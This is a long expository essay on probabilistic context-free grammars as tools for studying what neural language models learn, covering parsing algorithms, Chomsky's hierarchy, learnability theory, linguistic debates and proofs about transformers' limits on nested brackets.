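# Context-free grammars as models of what language models can learn

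## What a probabilistic context-free grammar is and how a model is trained on one

A context-free grammar (CFG) is a finite set of rules that each rewrite one symbol as a string of symbols, regardless of the symbols around it. Applying these rules repeatedly turns a start symbol into a sentence. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced such grammars in the 1950s to describe the syntax of human languages, and computer scientists use them to define programming languages. A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) also gives each rule a probability. These probabilities determine how likely each sentence is and make it possible to generate sentences at random.

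Researchers now also use PCFGs to study neural language models. They train a network on sentences from a grammar and then examine what it has learned. Because they know the grammar's rules and the structure and exact probability of each sentence, they can check whether the network has learned all of the rules. They can't do this for a model trained on web text, because nobody has a complete list of the rules behind that text. The drawback is that the sentences are artificial, so some findings may not hold for models that learn from real text.

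### Rules, hidden symbols and parse trees

A grammar has two kinds of symbol. Tokens, or terminals, make up the finished sentence. Hidden symbols, or nonterminals, stand for parts of a sentence that have not yet been expanded, such as "noun phrase". One hidden symbol, usually written S, is the start symbol. A rule has the form A → α, where A is a hidden symbol and α is a string of tokens, hidden symbols or both. In a PCFG, each rule has a probability, and the probabilities of all the rules for the same hidden symbol must sum to 1.

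Manning and Schütze (1999), in *Foundations of Statistical Natural Language Processing*, a textbook, use this grammar for a scrap of English:

| Hidden symbol | Expansions, with their probabilities |
|---|---|
| S (sentence) | NP VP (1.0) |
| NP (noun phrase) | NP PP (0.4); *stars* (0.18); *ears* (0.18); *astronomers* (0.1); *telescopes* (0.1); *saw* (0.04) |
| VP (verb phrase) | V NP (0.7); VP PP (0.3) |
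| PP (prepositional phrase) | P NP (1.0) |
| V (verb) | *saw* (1.0) |
| P (preposition) | *with* (1.0) |

The grammar generates a sentence by starting with S and replacing hidden symbols until only tokens remain, picking each rule at random according to its probability. The picks are independent, so the way a noun phrase expands does not depend on its position or the words around it. A parse tree records which rules produced which parts of the sentence. Because the picks are independent, the tree's probability is the product of the probabilities of its rules.

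The sentence "astronomers saw stars with ears" has two parse trees. In one, the stars have ears, and the product of the rule probabilities (leaving out those equal to 1) is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.0009072. In the other, "with ears" attaches to the verb phrase, so the astronomers use ears to see, and the product is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.0006804. The probability of the sentence is the sum of the two, 0.0015876.

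A string is ambiguous if it has more than one parse. The ambiguity in this example is global because the whole sentence has two parses. Local ambiguity affects only a fragment, and the rest of the sentence may resolve it. For example, "saw" can be a verb or a noun phrase (the tool), and "astronomers saw stars" is a complete sentence on its own. But no parse of all five words uses "saw" as a noun phrase or "astronomers saw stars" as a sentence.

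The independence assumption that simplifies the arithmetic also makes PCFGs weak models of real English. Manning and Schütze point out that a PCFG doesn't account for which words tend to occur together and assigns too much probability to very short sentences. In practice, it predicts English worse than an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous one or few. But a PCFG can represent phrases nested inside phrases to any depth.

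### One grammar worked through

Unlimited nesting needs only one hidden symbol, one token and two rules:

S → S S (probability 0.4)
S → a (probability 0.6)

The sentences of this grammar are strings of a's of every length from one upward. To produce "aa", the start symbol S has to double once and both copies have to become tokens, so P("aa") = 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144. To produce "aaa", S has to double twice and the three resulting copies have to become tokens, which has probability 0.4² × 0.6³ = 0.03456 for each parse. There are two parses, because after the first doubling either the left S or the right S can double again. *P(Expression|Grammar)* (Primožič, Todorovski and Petković, 2022) uses the same grammar as an example, giving each parse the probability p²(1 − p)³, where p is the probability of doubling, and adding the two. With p = 0.4, P("aaa") is about 0.069.

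Let L be the expected length of a sentence. With probability 0.6 the sentence is one token long, and with probability 0.4 it consists of two independent parts, each of expected length L. So L = 0.6 + 0.4 × 2L, which gives L = 3.

A language model has to predict what comes next, so it also needs the chance that the sentence stops at each point. Every sentence has at least one token, so the chance of stopping after one is the fraction of sentences with exactly one token, 0.6. A fraction 0.4 of sentences have at least two tokens, so the chance of stopping after two is 0.144 / 0.4 = 0.36. A fraction 1 − 0.6 − 0.144 = 0.256 have at least three, so the chance of stopping after three is 0.069 / 0.256 = 0.27. The chance keeps falling, approaching 0.04 without reaching it, because the longer the string is, the more likely it is that further S symbols are still waiting to be expanded. Even for a grammar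 this small, a predictor that looks back over a fixed number of tokens cannot be exactly right, because the chance of stopping depends on how many tokens the sentence has so far.

Generation from this grammar ends with probability 1, even though each doubling creates more symbols to expand. Chi and Geman (1998) show this in *Estimation of Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars* by looking at the height of the tree. Let x(h) be the probability that a tree finishes within h levels, so x(1) = 0.6. A tree finishes within h + 1 levels if it ends at once or if it doubles and both halves finish within h levels, so x(h+1) = 0.6 + 0.4 x(h)². The values rise from 0.6 to 0.744, 0.821, 0.870 and so on, and their limit must solve x = 0.6 + 0.4x². The solutions are 1 and 1.5, and a probability cannot exceed 1, so the limit is 1.

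Whether generation ends depends on the expected number of new S symbols that each S produces, which here is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. When that number is below 1, the number of S symbols left to expand tends to fall to zero. For a general doubling probability p, the expected length is (1 − p)/(1 − 2p), which is 5.5 tokens at p = 0.45 and 25.5 at p = 0.49. At p = 0.5, each S produces one new S on average. Generation still ends with certainty, but the expected length is infinite because, although most sentences are short, a few are extremely long. Above p = 0.5, some derivations never finish. *Statistical Properties of Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars* (Chi, 1999) gives the total probability of finite trees as the smaller of 1 and 1/p − 1. At p = 2/3, finite trees have a total probability of one half, and infinite trees account for the rest.

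Grammars with several hidden symbols need a matrix in place of the single number 0.8. Each entry is the expected number of symbols of one type produced by expanding a symbol of another type. According to a theorem in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), generation ends with certainty if the largest eigenvalue of this matrix is below 1 in absolute value, and may run forever if it is above 1. A grammar written for an experiment has to keep this value below 1, and preferably well below, because a network can only read sentences up to a certain length.

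### The inside algorithm

Adding up parses one by one soon becomes impractical. Under the two-rule grammar, a string of twenty a's has 1,767,263,190 parses. The inside algorithm, which J. K. Baker described in 1979 in work on speech recognition, avoids listing them by using dynamic programming. It solves each small problem once, stores the answer in a table and builds larger answers from the stored ones.

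The usual version assumes that each rule produces either two hidden symbols or one token, a format with the name Chomsky normal form. (Any PCFG has an equivalent in this form.) Write β(X, i, j) for the probability that hidden symbol X generates exactly the tokens from position i to position j. For a single token, this is just the probability of a rule:

β(X, i, i) = P(X → token i)

A longer span must come from a rule X → Y Z, with Y generating the left part and Z the right part. The algorithm sums over all such rules and over every place k where the left part might end:

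β(X, i, j) = Σ P(X → Y Z) × β(Y, i, k) × β(Z, k+1, j)

The string "aaa" can be cut in two places, which gives 0.4 × (0.6 × 0.144 + 0.144 × 0.6) = 0.069, the same answer as before. In the English example, only the cell for the verb phrase "saw stars with ears" combines two readings. A cut after "saw" contributes 0.009072 and a cut after "stars" contributes 0.006804, for a total of 0.015876. The entry for S over the whole sentence is the probability of the sentence.

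The running time grows with the cube of the sentence length. A sentence of n tokens has about n²/2 spans, and each span can be cut in up to n − 1 places. The string of twenty a's has 1,330 combinations of span and cut. The algorithm checks every rule at each combination, so the time also grows with the size of the grammar. Nowak and Cotterell (2023), in *A Fast Algorithm for Computing Prefix Probabilities*, mention methods that use fast matrix multiplication to run in less than cubic time, but say these have little practical use.

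The inside algorithm computes the probability of a finished sentence, but predicting the next token requires the prefix probability, which is the total probability of all sentences that begin with the tokens so far. Stolcke (1993), in *An Efficient Probabilistic Context-Free Parsing Algorithm that Computes Prefix Probabilities*, relates next-token probabilities to prefix probabilities. The probability that token x comes next is the prefix probability of the string with x added, divided by the prefix probability of the string without it. The probability that the sentence ends there is the probability of the string as a complete sentence, divided by its prefix probability.

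A prefix has infinitely many continuations, but Nowak and Cotterell explain a recursion, due to Jelinek and Lafferty, that sums over them exactly. Consider the smallest part of the tree that covers the whole prefix. Its left branch ends within the prefix, so we use an inside probability for it. Its right branch may continue past the end of the prefix, so we use the prefix probability of a shorter string. This part of the tree may sit under any number of earlier doublings along the left edge, which together contribute a factor of 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + … = 2/3. For "aaa" the result is 2/3 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.144 × 1) = 0.256, which matches the figure above. This calculation also takes time cubic in the length.

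If one token is missing from a sentence of known length, a second pass over the table, called the outside pass, finds it. This pass works from the top of the tree down and computes, for each hidden symbol and span, the joint probability of that symbol and everything outside the span. The inside and outside passes together make up the inside-outside algorithm. The outside pass also rules out symbols that fit their own span but not the whole sentence. In the English example, the inside table contains an S over "astronomers saw stars" with probability 0.0126, but its outside probability is zero because no rule could fit that S into the longer sentence.

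Inside-outside is much simpler when the shape of the tree is known in advance, because each hidden symbol then has only one possible span and the algorithm doesn't need to try different cuts. It reduces to belief propagation, a method for exact inference on a tree. Each node sends its parent a list of probabilities, one for each symbol the node might be, and parents then send lists back down, starting from the root. Sato (2007) proved a general form of this correspondence in *Inside-Outside Probability Computation for Belief Propagation*. The amount of computation grows linearly with the size of the tree, as Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) note in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*.

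For example, suppose the last word of "astronomers saw stars with ears" is hidden, and the tree is the one in which the stars have ears. The message from "with" shows that its parent is a prepositional phrase, and the message back down shows that the missing word is a noun phrase. In this grammar, a noun phrase is a single word with probability 0.6, so dividing each word's probability by 0.6 gives the exact prediction, which is 0.3 each for "ears" and "stars", 0.17 each for "astronomers" and "telescopes", and 0.07 for "saw".

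### Training a network and measuring what it learned

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a string gives the probability of the whole string. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes large language models this way. Like a PCFG, a chatbot's network therefore defines a probability distribution over strings of tokens.

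The networks in these experiments are mostly transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer first turns each token and its position into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates each vector with a weighted mixture of information from other positions, using weights that the network computes from the vectors. A small fully connected network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the current position into a probability for each possible token. A next-token model can use only the current and earlier positions. Some experiments instead use a masked model, which fills in a hidden token from the text on both sides.

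Training text is easy to generate. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025), for example, expands S until the grammar produces an end marker, then starts again, joining the strings until they fill the transformer's maximum input length. At each position, the network predicts the next token, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39. The average of these losses is the cross-entropy loss, and training adjusts the network's weights after each batch to reduce it. The network receives only tokens during training, not the grammar's rules, hidden symbols or trees.

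The loss cannot fall to zero, because the grammar generates sentences randomly. The lowest loss any predictor can reach is called the entropy floor. After the first "a" in the two-rule grammar, the sentence stops with probability 0.6 and continues with probability 0.4, so a predictor that assigns exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 0.67 at that point. After three tokens, the floor is 0.58.

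The amount by which a model's average loss exceeds the floor is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For the true distribution P and the model's distribution Q, it is the average under P of log(P/Q), and it is zero only if the two agree. Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026), in *Unraveling Syntax*, state the relation as

loss = KL divergence + entropy

Suppose a model learns that the chance of stopping after the first token is 0.6 and uses that same chance after every token. Its KL divergence from the grammar is zero after one token, 0.12 after two and 0.22 after three. The raw losses at those points are 0.67, 0.77 and 0.81. Without the floor, which is the entropy of the grammar's next-token distribution, we couldn't tell how much of each loss comes from the model's error.

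Researchers use the known distribution in several ways. *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (2025), which uses simpler, finite-state generators, subtracts the generator's entropy from the model's measured cross-entropy. Garnier-Brun and colleagues compare a transformer's predicted probabilities with those from belief propagation, input by input. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026), which also uses finite-state generators, takes the full distribution at each position as the training target. This teaches the network more per example than one sampled token would. Because a model can have a low KL divergence overall and still fail on a rare part of the generator, the paper also splits the divergence into contributions from individual states and transitions.

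None of these measures shows how the network arrives at its predictions. To study that, researchers often use linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property, such as the hidden symbol above a group of tokens, from the network's activations (the vectors inside it). It multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a constant and converts the result into probabilities. *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) fits separate probes after each layer and at several stages of training, each on 32,768 sentences, and tests them on other sentences. Because a linear probe can compute so little by itself, high accuracy suggests that the network has already computed the hidden symbol, but it doesn't prove that the network uses that information for its predictions.

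### What a grammar offers that web text does not

Probing requires correct labels. With a grammar, these come from the parse tree, which the program can store when it generates a sentence. Labels for web text have to come from human annotators or from a parser that makes mistakes, and linguists disagree about some of the categories.

The exact probabilities matter just as much, because they let the experimenter calculate the entropy floor of a PCFG and the best loss for a predictor that knows only part of the grammar. Nobody knows the entropy floor of English, so when a model's loss on web text stops falling, we can't tell from the loss alone whether the cause is a limit of the model or the unpredictability of the text. Parley calculates these values for a PCFG and compares them with the plateaus in a transformer's learning curve.

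An experimenter can also change one source of difficulty at a time. This is hard in English, where long sentences, rare words and deep nesting tend to come together. In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) control ambiguity by changing the fraction of possible symbol combinations that the rules allow. Their grammars extend the Random Hierarchy Model, a family of PCFGs with random rules and a fixed tree shape, to trees of varying shape. Garnier-Brun and colleagues keep the tree fixed and remove the statistical links between distant tokens above a chosen level of the tree.

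Finally, even a small grammar can generate far more sentences than any training set could contain. The one in Parley's experiments has only three levels of rules and eight symbols at each level, yet it generates about 10¹⁶ different sentences from a single tree shape, and there are 1,872 shapes. The test sentences do not overlap with the training sentences, so a network that predicts them well cannot have memorised them.

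## From Chomsky's grammars to test data for neural networks

Chomsky presented context-free grammars as an improvement on the statistical models that engineers were using in the 1950s, but he argued that describing English required something stronger. In *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956), he judged each kind of grammar by whether it could generate all the sentences of English and nothing else, and do so simply. He made the same case at greater length in *Syntactic Structures* (1957).

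### Nested and crossing dependencies

The weakest grammar Chomsky considered is a finite-state machine. It has a fixed number of states and produces a word each time it moves from one state to another. If each move has a probability, the machine is the Markov process of communication theory. An n-gram model is the special case in which the state is the last few words.

An n-gram model can't connect words that lie further apart than its window, but a finite-state machine can. Chomsky's example has three states and produces an *a*, any number of *b*'s and another *a*, or else a *c*, any number of *b*'s and another *c*. The first and last letters always match, however many *b*'s come between, because the machine passes through a different state for each first letter. A finite-state machine runs into trouble when it has to store many such choices at once.

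English sentences can require this. "If" needs a later "then", "either" needs "or", and "the man who said that …" needs "is", not "are". A whole sentence fits between the two halves of each pair, and that sentence can contain another pair: "If either the man who said that it is raining is arriving today or the train is late, then we should wait." The speaker has to close the pairs in reverse order. If m pairs are open and each could be one of two kinds, there are 2^m combinations, and each needs its own state. Ten open pairs need 1,024 states and twenty need over a million. No fixed number of states is enough for every depth of nesting, so no finite-state machine generates exactly the sentences of English.

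To the objection that nobody nests twenty clauses, Chomsky replied that a limit on depth would make a finite-state grammar possible, since even a list of sentences counts as one, but the grammar would be too complicated to be useful. The proof therefore applies to an idealised English with no limit on nesting, and can't show by itself that a neural network will fail on real text, where the nesting is shallow.

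Context-free rules can generate nested patterns. The rules Z → ab and Z → aZb generate *ab*, *aabb*, *aaabbb* and so on. Each use of the second rule adds one *a* on the left and one *b* on the right, so the numbers of *a*s and *b*s always match. Similar rules generate mirror-image strings such as *abba*, which have the same pattern as nested pairs in English. But no context-free grammar generates the copying language, in which each string is a sequence followed by an exact copy of itself, as in *abbabb*. Chomsky wrote that he did not know whether English, or any other real language, went beyond context-free grammars in this way.

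Stuart Shieber showed in 1985 that Swiss German is not context-free. In its subordinate clauses, several objects can come first, followed by their verbs in the same order: *mer d'chind em Hans es huus lönd hälfe aastriiche*, word for word "we the children Hans the house let help paint". The children go with "let", Hans with "help" and the house with "paint", so lines linking each object to its verb would cross. "Help" also requires a dative object and "let" an accusative one, so a mismatch is ungrammatical.

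Shieber looked only at clauses in which the accusative objects come before the dative ones, and the "let" verbs before the "help" verbs. These clauses must have as many accusative objects as "let" verbs and as many dative objects as "help" verbs. This is the pattern aᵐbⁿcᵐdⁿ, which no context-free grammar generates. Using a finite-state pattern to select sentences from a context-free language always leaves a context-free language, so Swiss German as a whole is not context-free. Like Chomsky's proof, this one assumes no limit on the number of verbs. Shieber's result means that experiments with context-free grammars leave out a kind of structure that some languages have.

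Chomsky objected that context-free grammars describe English clumsily. In "has been taking", the ending *-en* belongs with "have" but appears on "be", and *-ing* belongs with "be" but appears on "take". A context-free grammar can list the permitted combinations, but a single rule that moves each ending past the next verb covers them all. Passives raise a similar problem. "The man ate the food" and "the food was eaten by the man" obey the same restrictions on which nouns go with which verbs, and a context-free grammar has to state those restrictions twice. Chomsky preferred to derive the passive from the active with a transformation, a rule that rearranges a sentence according to its phrase structure.

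Transformations turned out to be too powerful. Levelt recounts in *Postscript* (2008) that Peters and Ritchie proved in 1973 that the most advanced transformational grammar of the time could generate anything a Turing machine could, so the theory ruled out almost no languages. Chomsky had already ranked grammars by their power in *On certain formal properties of grammars* (1959), from Turing machines down to finite-state machines. Context-free grammars fall between the two. They are powerful enough to allow unlimited nesting but restricted enough that a computer can parse their sentences efficiently.

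### Grammatical and probable

Chomsky also rejected the idea that a grammatical sentence is just a probable one. He compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both are nonsense, but English speakers recognise only the first as grammatical. He assumed that neither sentence, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English, and argued that any statistical model would therefore rule out both "on identical grounds".

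Pereira (2000) argues in *Formal grammar and information theory* that this conclusion doesn't follow. It assumes that a statistical model gives zero probability to anything it hasn't seen, which is true only if the model uses raw frequencies. Statisticians had long known how to reserve some probability for unseen events. Turing and Good's method appeared in 1953, four years before *Syntactic Structures*.

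Pereira tested the point with a model that uses the previous word to assign probabilities to 16 hidden classes, each of which assigns probabilities to the next word. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, this model needs about 320,000 numbers, compared with 100 million for a table of all word pairs. It can therefore learn that one type of word tends to follow another, even if it has never seen the particular pair. After training on newspaper text, it made Chomsky's grammatical sentence about 200,000 times as probable as the reversed one.

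This answers Chomsky's example but not all of his argument. He also said that if we ranked strings by probability, grammatical and ungrammatical ones would be scattered throughout the list. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) agree in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*. The language model GPT-2 gives "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" only 2⁻⁵⁵, because the grammatical sentence has rarer words. Pereira's comparison avoids this problem by using the same words in both strings. In a similar test, Futrell (2026) reports that GPT-2 gives "Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily" a probability of about 2⁻⁹⁰ and its reversal about 2⁻⁹³, so the grammatical order is only about eight times as probable.

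Pereira's ratio doesn't answer a more fundamental objection, which Manning (2003) summarises in *Probabilistic syntax*. Chomsky wanted linguistics to describe the language system inside a speaker's mind, and the probabilities of observed sentences describe something else.

### Putting probabilities on the rules

Grammars and statistics are easy to combine. Abney (1995) stresses that adding probabilities to a grammar doesn't mean rejecting it. The mathematics of probabilistic grammars came from outside Chomsky's programme. In 1973, Taylor Booth and Richard Thompson worked out the matrix condition, given in the previous section, under which generation is certain to end.

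Researchers still needed a way to estimate the rule probabilities. If a corpus comes with parse trees, they can count how often each rule occurs and divide by the number of times its hidden symbol occurs. Baker's 1979 work, the source of the inside algorithm, showed how to estimate the probabilities without parse trees. His method starts with guessed probabilities, uses them to calculate how likely each parse of each sentence is, and counts the rules in each parse in proportion to that likelihood.

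Under the grammar from the previous section, the reading of "astronomers saw stars with ears" in which the stars have ears accounts for 57% of the sentence's probability, so the rule NP → NP PP gets credit for 0.57 of a use. Each reading also has three single-word noun phrases, which makes 3.57 noun-phrase expansions on average. From this sentence alone, the new probability of NP → NP PP is 0.57/3.57 = 0.16, down from 0.4. With a real corpus, the method adds up these counts over all the sentences, updates every rule's probability and repeats the process.

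No round makes the training text less probable, but the process can stop improving too soon. Parley and colleagues point out that it isn't guaranteed to find the best probabilities, and that the optimisation problem is intractable in general. This is an early sign of a difficulty that neural networks share. A practical learning method may fail to find a grammar even when the sentences contain enough information to identify it.

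### What sentences alone can teach

E. Mark Gold studied whether example sentences carry enough information to learn a language, setting aside how much computation the learning takes. In his 1967 paper, a teacher picks a language from a class that the learner knows in advance. The teacher presents sentences from the language one at a time, in any order and with any repetitions, as long as every sentence eventually appears. After each sentence, the learner names a grammar. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the same correct grammar. To learn the class, a single learner must succeed on every language in it, whatever the order of presentation.

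Gold proved that a learner shown only grammatical sentences cannot learn every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. The context-free languages and the finite-state languages are both such classes. To see why, suppose the infinite language is a, aa, aaa and so on. The teacher repeats "a" until the learner names the language containing only "a", which it must eventually do or it would fail on that finite language. The teacher then adds "aa" and repeats both strings until the learner names the language containing just those two, and so on. The learner keeps changing its answer forever, although the teacher is presenting every sentence of the infinite language. If the teacher also supplies strings labelled as ungrammatical, the context-free languages become learnable.

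Because parents seldom label ungrammatical sentences for their children, many linguists saw Gold's theorem as support for innate grammar. One of the claims Norvig answers in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* is that statistical models "have been proven incapable of learning language". Gold's theorem shows only that a learner in his setting can't succeed on certain large classes of languages. A smaller class may be learnable, and the proof doesn't show that the restriction to such a class has to be specific to language.

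In his 1969 thesis, James Horning instead assumed that the sentences are independent random draws from a PCFG. He gave the learner a prior probability for each candidate grammar, with simpler grammars favoured. The learner updates these probabilities as sentences arrive and, with probability 1, eventually settles on a correct grammar from positive examples alone.

When sentences are sampled at random, the absence of a sentence is informative. Suppose a learner has heard "a" twenty times and nothing else. In Gold's setting, this is compatible with the infinite language, because the teacher can withhold "aa" until the learner settles on a guess. Random sampling doesn't depend on the learner's guesses. If the sentences came from the two-rule grammar of the previous section, in which "a" has probability 0.6, twenty in a row would have probability 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. A grammar that generates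 only "a" gives them probability 1.

A network that trains on random samples from a PCFG is in Horning's situation. Gold's theorem gives no reason to expect it to fail, because nobody chooses its sentences to mislead it and it only needs to approximate the right probabilities, not name the exact grammar. But Horning's theorem gives little reason to expect it to succeed, because his learner searches through all candidate grammars, whereas a network adjusts its weights in small steps and may never reach a good solution. As Pereira notes, Horning's result also doesn't relate sample size to how well the learner generalises. Applying the result to English requires the further assumption that a PCFG produced the text.

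### Small grammars and recurrent networks

By the time neural networks could process sentences, small grammars were an obvious source of training data. Jeffrey Elman used a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and updates a single vector, its hidden state, after each word. Everything the network retains about the sentence has to fit into that vector.

In 1991, Elman trained such a network to predict the next word in sentences from a phrase-structure grammar with about two dozen words. Verbs had to agree with their subjects even when relative clauses, sometimes nested, came between them. Since several words can usually come next, he compared the network's outputs with the probability of each possible next word. The network largely learned the agreement rule, and its hidden states differed depending on whether the subject was singular or plural and how deeply the clause was nested.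 It succeeded only when he began with simple sentences and added complex ones in stages. But in 1999, Douglas Rohde and David Plaut found that similar networks could learn without this staging, so Elman's result depended on details of his set-up.

Other researchers reduced the problem to Chomsky's string aⁿbⁿ. Networks like Elman's could learn it, but they tended to fail on strings not much longer than the longest in training. Felix Gers and Jürgen Schmidhuber did much better in 2001 with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps and what it overwrites. Trained on strings with at most 10 *a*'s, their best network handled strings with up to 1,000. Their LSTMs also learned aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which no context-free grammar generates.

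These languages require counting but not parsing. To predict the end of aⁿbⁿ, a network can add 1 for each *a* and subtract 1 for each *b*. For aⁿbⁿcⁿ, it can use a second counter for the *c*'s. The mirror-image language is context-free, so it ranks below aⁿbⁿcⁿ in Chomsky's hierarchy, but it requires more memory because the network has to store which letter came at each position. A good score on a counting language therefore doesn't show that a network can keep track of nested clauses, and Chomsky's hierarchy is a poor guide to which languages are hard for networks.

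Many researchers doubted that any of this would carry over to real language. Futrell and Mahowald quote a 2006 assessment by Chater and colleagues that connectionist simulations typically used small artificial languages and "often scale poorly". Later results were better than that suggests. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (Linzen and Baroni, 2020) describes an LSTM that learned to predict whether the next verb in an English sentence should be singular or plural. It was right more than 99% of the time overall, but that figure means little because in most English sentences the subject is the last noun before the verb. When four misleading nouns stood between the subject and the verb, it was right 82% of the time.

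In another study that Linzen and Baroni review, Gulordava and colleagues trained LSTMs only to predict the next word, then tested them on nonsense like "the colorless green ideas near the duck". The LSTMs handled subject-verb agreement only slightly worse than in ordinary sentences. But LSTMs did poorly on sentences like "the farmer that the parents love swims", in which one subject and verb enclose another. Chomsky used this kind of nesting to argue against finite-state machines. Such sentences are rare in ordinary text, but an experimenter can generate as many as needed with a grammar.

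### The poverty of the stimulus

The success of much larger networks has revived the argument over innate grammar. In *The Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, Lasnik and Lidz (2016) state Chomsky's position that what we know about our language goes far beyond what our experience could determine, so much of that knowledge must come from our biology. The usual example is the question "Is the man who is tall happy?" Simple questions such as "Is the man happy?" fit both a rule that moves the first "is" to the front and one that moves the main clause's "is." Chomsky argued that children adopt the second rule without needing examples that rule out the first. Neural networks have learned either rule, depending on how researchers trained them. In *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited*, Berwick, Pietroski and colleagues (2011), including Chomsky, describe the mind's contribution as an "innate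 schematism" that it applies to experience.

Pereira accepted in 2000 that a learner needs restrictions to generalise from limited data, but he denied that they have to be specific to language. Learning theory measures how many distinctions a class of models can make, whatever form the models take, and some infinite classes are learnable by this measure. He also cited evidence that sentences supposedly missing from children's experience are fairly common.

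In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) object that language models have no limit on what they can learn and so can't distinguish possible languages from impossible ones. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, add that the models analyse "flattened" strings of words, while the human mind builds hierarchical structures that determine meaning. They write that children can build syntactic structures without any relevant input, and go through stages in which they use structures that the adults around them don't. Language models need enormous amounts of text and show nothing like these stages, so Bolhuis and colleagues conclude that the models reveal nothing about how children learn.

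Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that a system can learn from strings and still represent more than strings. PCFGs support this point because they are both probabilistic and hierarchical, and Baker's method estimates their rule probabilities from sentences without parse trees. Researchers have to test whether a given network has learned such a structure.

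Futrell and Mahowald's main argument concerns inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer one generalisation over another when both fit the data. They agree that every learner needs it. Generative linguists usually looked for it in hard limits on the grammars a child can consider. Large neural networks are limited so loosely that they can memorise their training data, yet they often generalise better than more restricted models. Futrell and Mahowald attribute this to soft preferences for simple solutions. They conclude that hard, language-specific limits are no longer logically necessary, though humans could still have them. That conclusion seems right, but it doesn't refute Chomsky. Neural networks show that one kind of learner can manage without built-in grammar, which leaves open how children learn language.

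The two sides also disagree about impossible languages, such as ones whose rules depend on counting words. In 2024, Futrell, Mahowald and other researchers trained language models on English and on altered versions of it, and they report that every altered version was harder to learn. Bolhuis and colleagues answer that the hardest version was randomly shuffled text, which is not a language, and that the other differences were small or had non-linguistic explanations. They cite two other studies in which models learned reversed English about as well as normal English.

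Both sides cite the same 2003 experiment on people by Musso and colleagues. Bolhuis and colleagues take it as evidence that the brain processes real and impossible rules differently. Futrell and Mahowald point out that the participants learned the impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. If so, being able to learn an impossible language doesn't by itself make a learner irrelevant to human language.

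Chomsky's side has a stronger case on the amount of data. Futrell and Mahowald concede that language models learn from orders of magnitude more text than children hear, and that a form of the argument is "still alive" for this reason. But they doubt that a lack of built-in grammar explains the difference. Networks built to process sentences along the branches of a parse tree learn from somewhat less text than ordinary networks, but they still need far more than a child does.

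## What transformers can compute in principle: proofs about parsing

Researchers usually prove that a transformer can parse by constructing weights that make it carry out a parsing algorithm. This shows that the algorithm is expressible, meaning that some weights implement it, but not that it is learnable, because training may never reach those weights. If a proof shows that no weights let a transformer do a task, then training can't teach it the task either. Both kinds of proof are about a simplified transformer, and small changes to the simplifying assumptions can reverse the result.

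The proofs also concern different tasks. In some, the network must recognise a language, which means deciding whether a finished string belongs to it. In others, it must predict tokens, either by giving their exact probabilities or just by avoiding tokens that the grammar forbids.

### Brackets without a depth limit

The usual test of nesting is a Dyck language, the set of correctly nested strings of brackets. With two types of bracket, "([])[]" belongs to the language and "([)]" doesn't. Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved that every context-free language can be made from a Dyck language with enough bracket types by keeping only the strings that match a finite-state pattern and then replacing the brackets with other symbols. Dyck languages therefore capture the essential difficulty of all context-free languages.

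Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that a transformer of fixed size fails on some bracket strings once they are long enough. The first version of the proof assumes hard attention. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads that run in parallel, and under hard attention each head reads only the position with the highest score. The proof fixes a small share of the tokens at values that score highly, so each head in the first layer can read only a few positions. Repeating this for every layer leaves an output that depends on a limited number of the remaining tokens, however long the string is. Suppose the first fifth of the string is all opening brackets and the last fifth is all closing ones. The free tokens in between can still make the string balanced or unbalanced, but the output depends on only a limited number of them,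 so the network must get some strings wrong.

The argument doesn't apply to aⁿbⁿ, the language that early recurrent networks learned by counting. A hard-attention transformer can recognise it by finding the length of the string and then looking for a *b* in the first half or an *a* in the second. An attention head only has to find one misplaced letter for the transformer to reject the string.

Real transformers use soft attention, which gives every position some share of the weight. If all the scores lie between −3 and 3, one position in a string of n tokens can get a share of at most e⁶/(e⁶ + n − 1). That is 80% for 100 tokens, 29% for 1,000 and 0.4% for 100,000. Hahn showed that if we change any one token other than the last, the effect on the final vector shrinks in proportion to 1/n. But a single bracket can determine the right prediction. If the only open bracket in a long prefix is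 "(", the next closing bracket must be ")", and if we change the open bracket to "[", the closing one must be "]". For long inputs, the network makes almost the same prediction in both cases.

Hahn used a PCFG that expands S to (S)S, to [S]S or to nothing. In long strings, there is a constant chance that the next token closes a bracket whose type the network can predict no better than chance. Each such prediction adds at least log 2, or about 0.69, to the expected loss, whereas a predictor that tracks which bracket is open has no loss for the type. This difference puts a lower limit on the KL divergence between the grammar's distribution and the network's.

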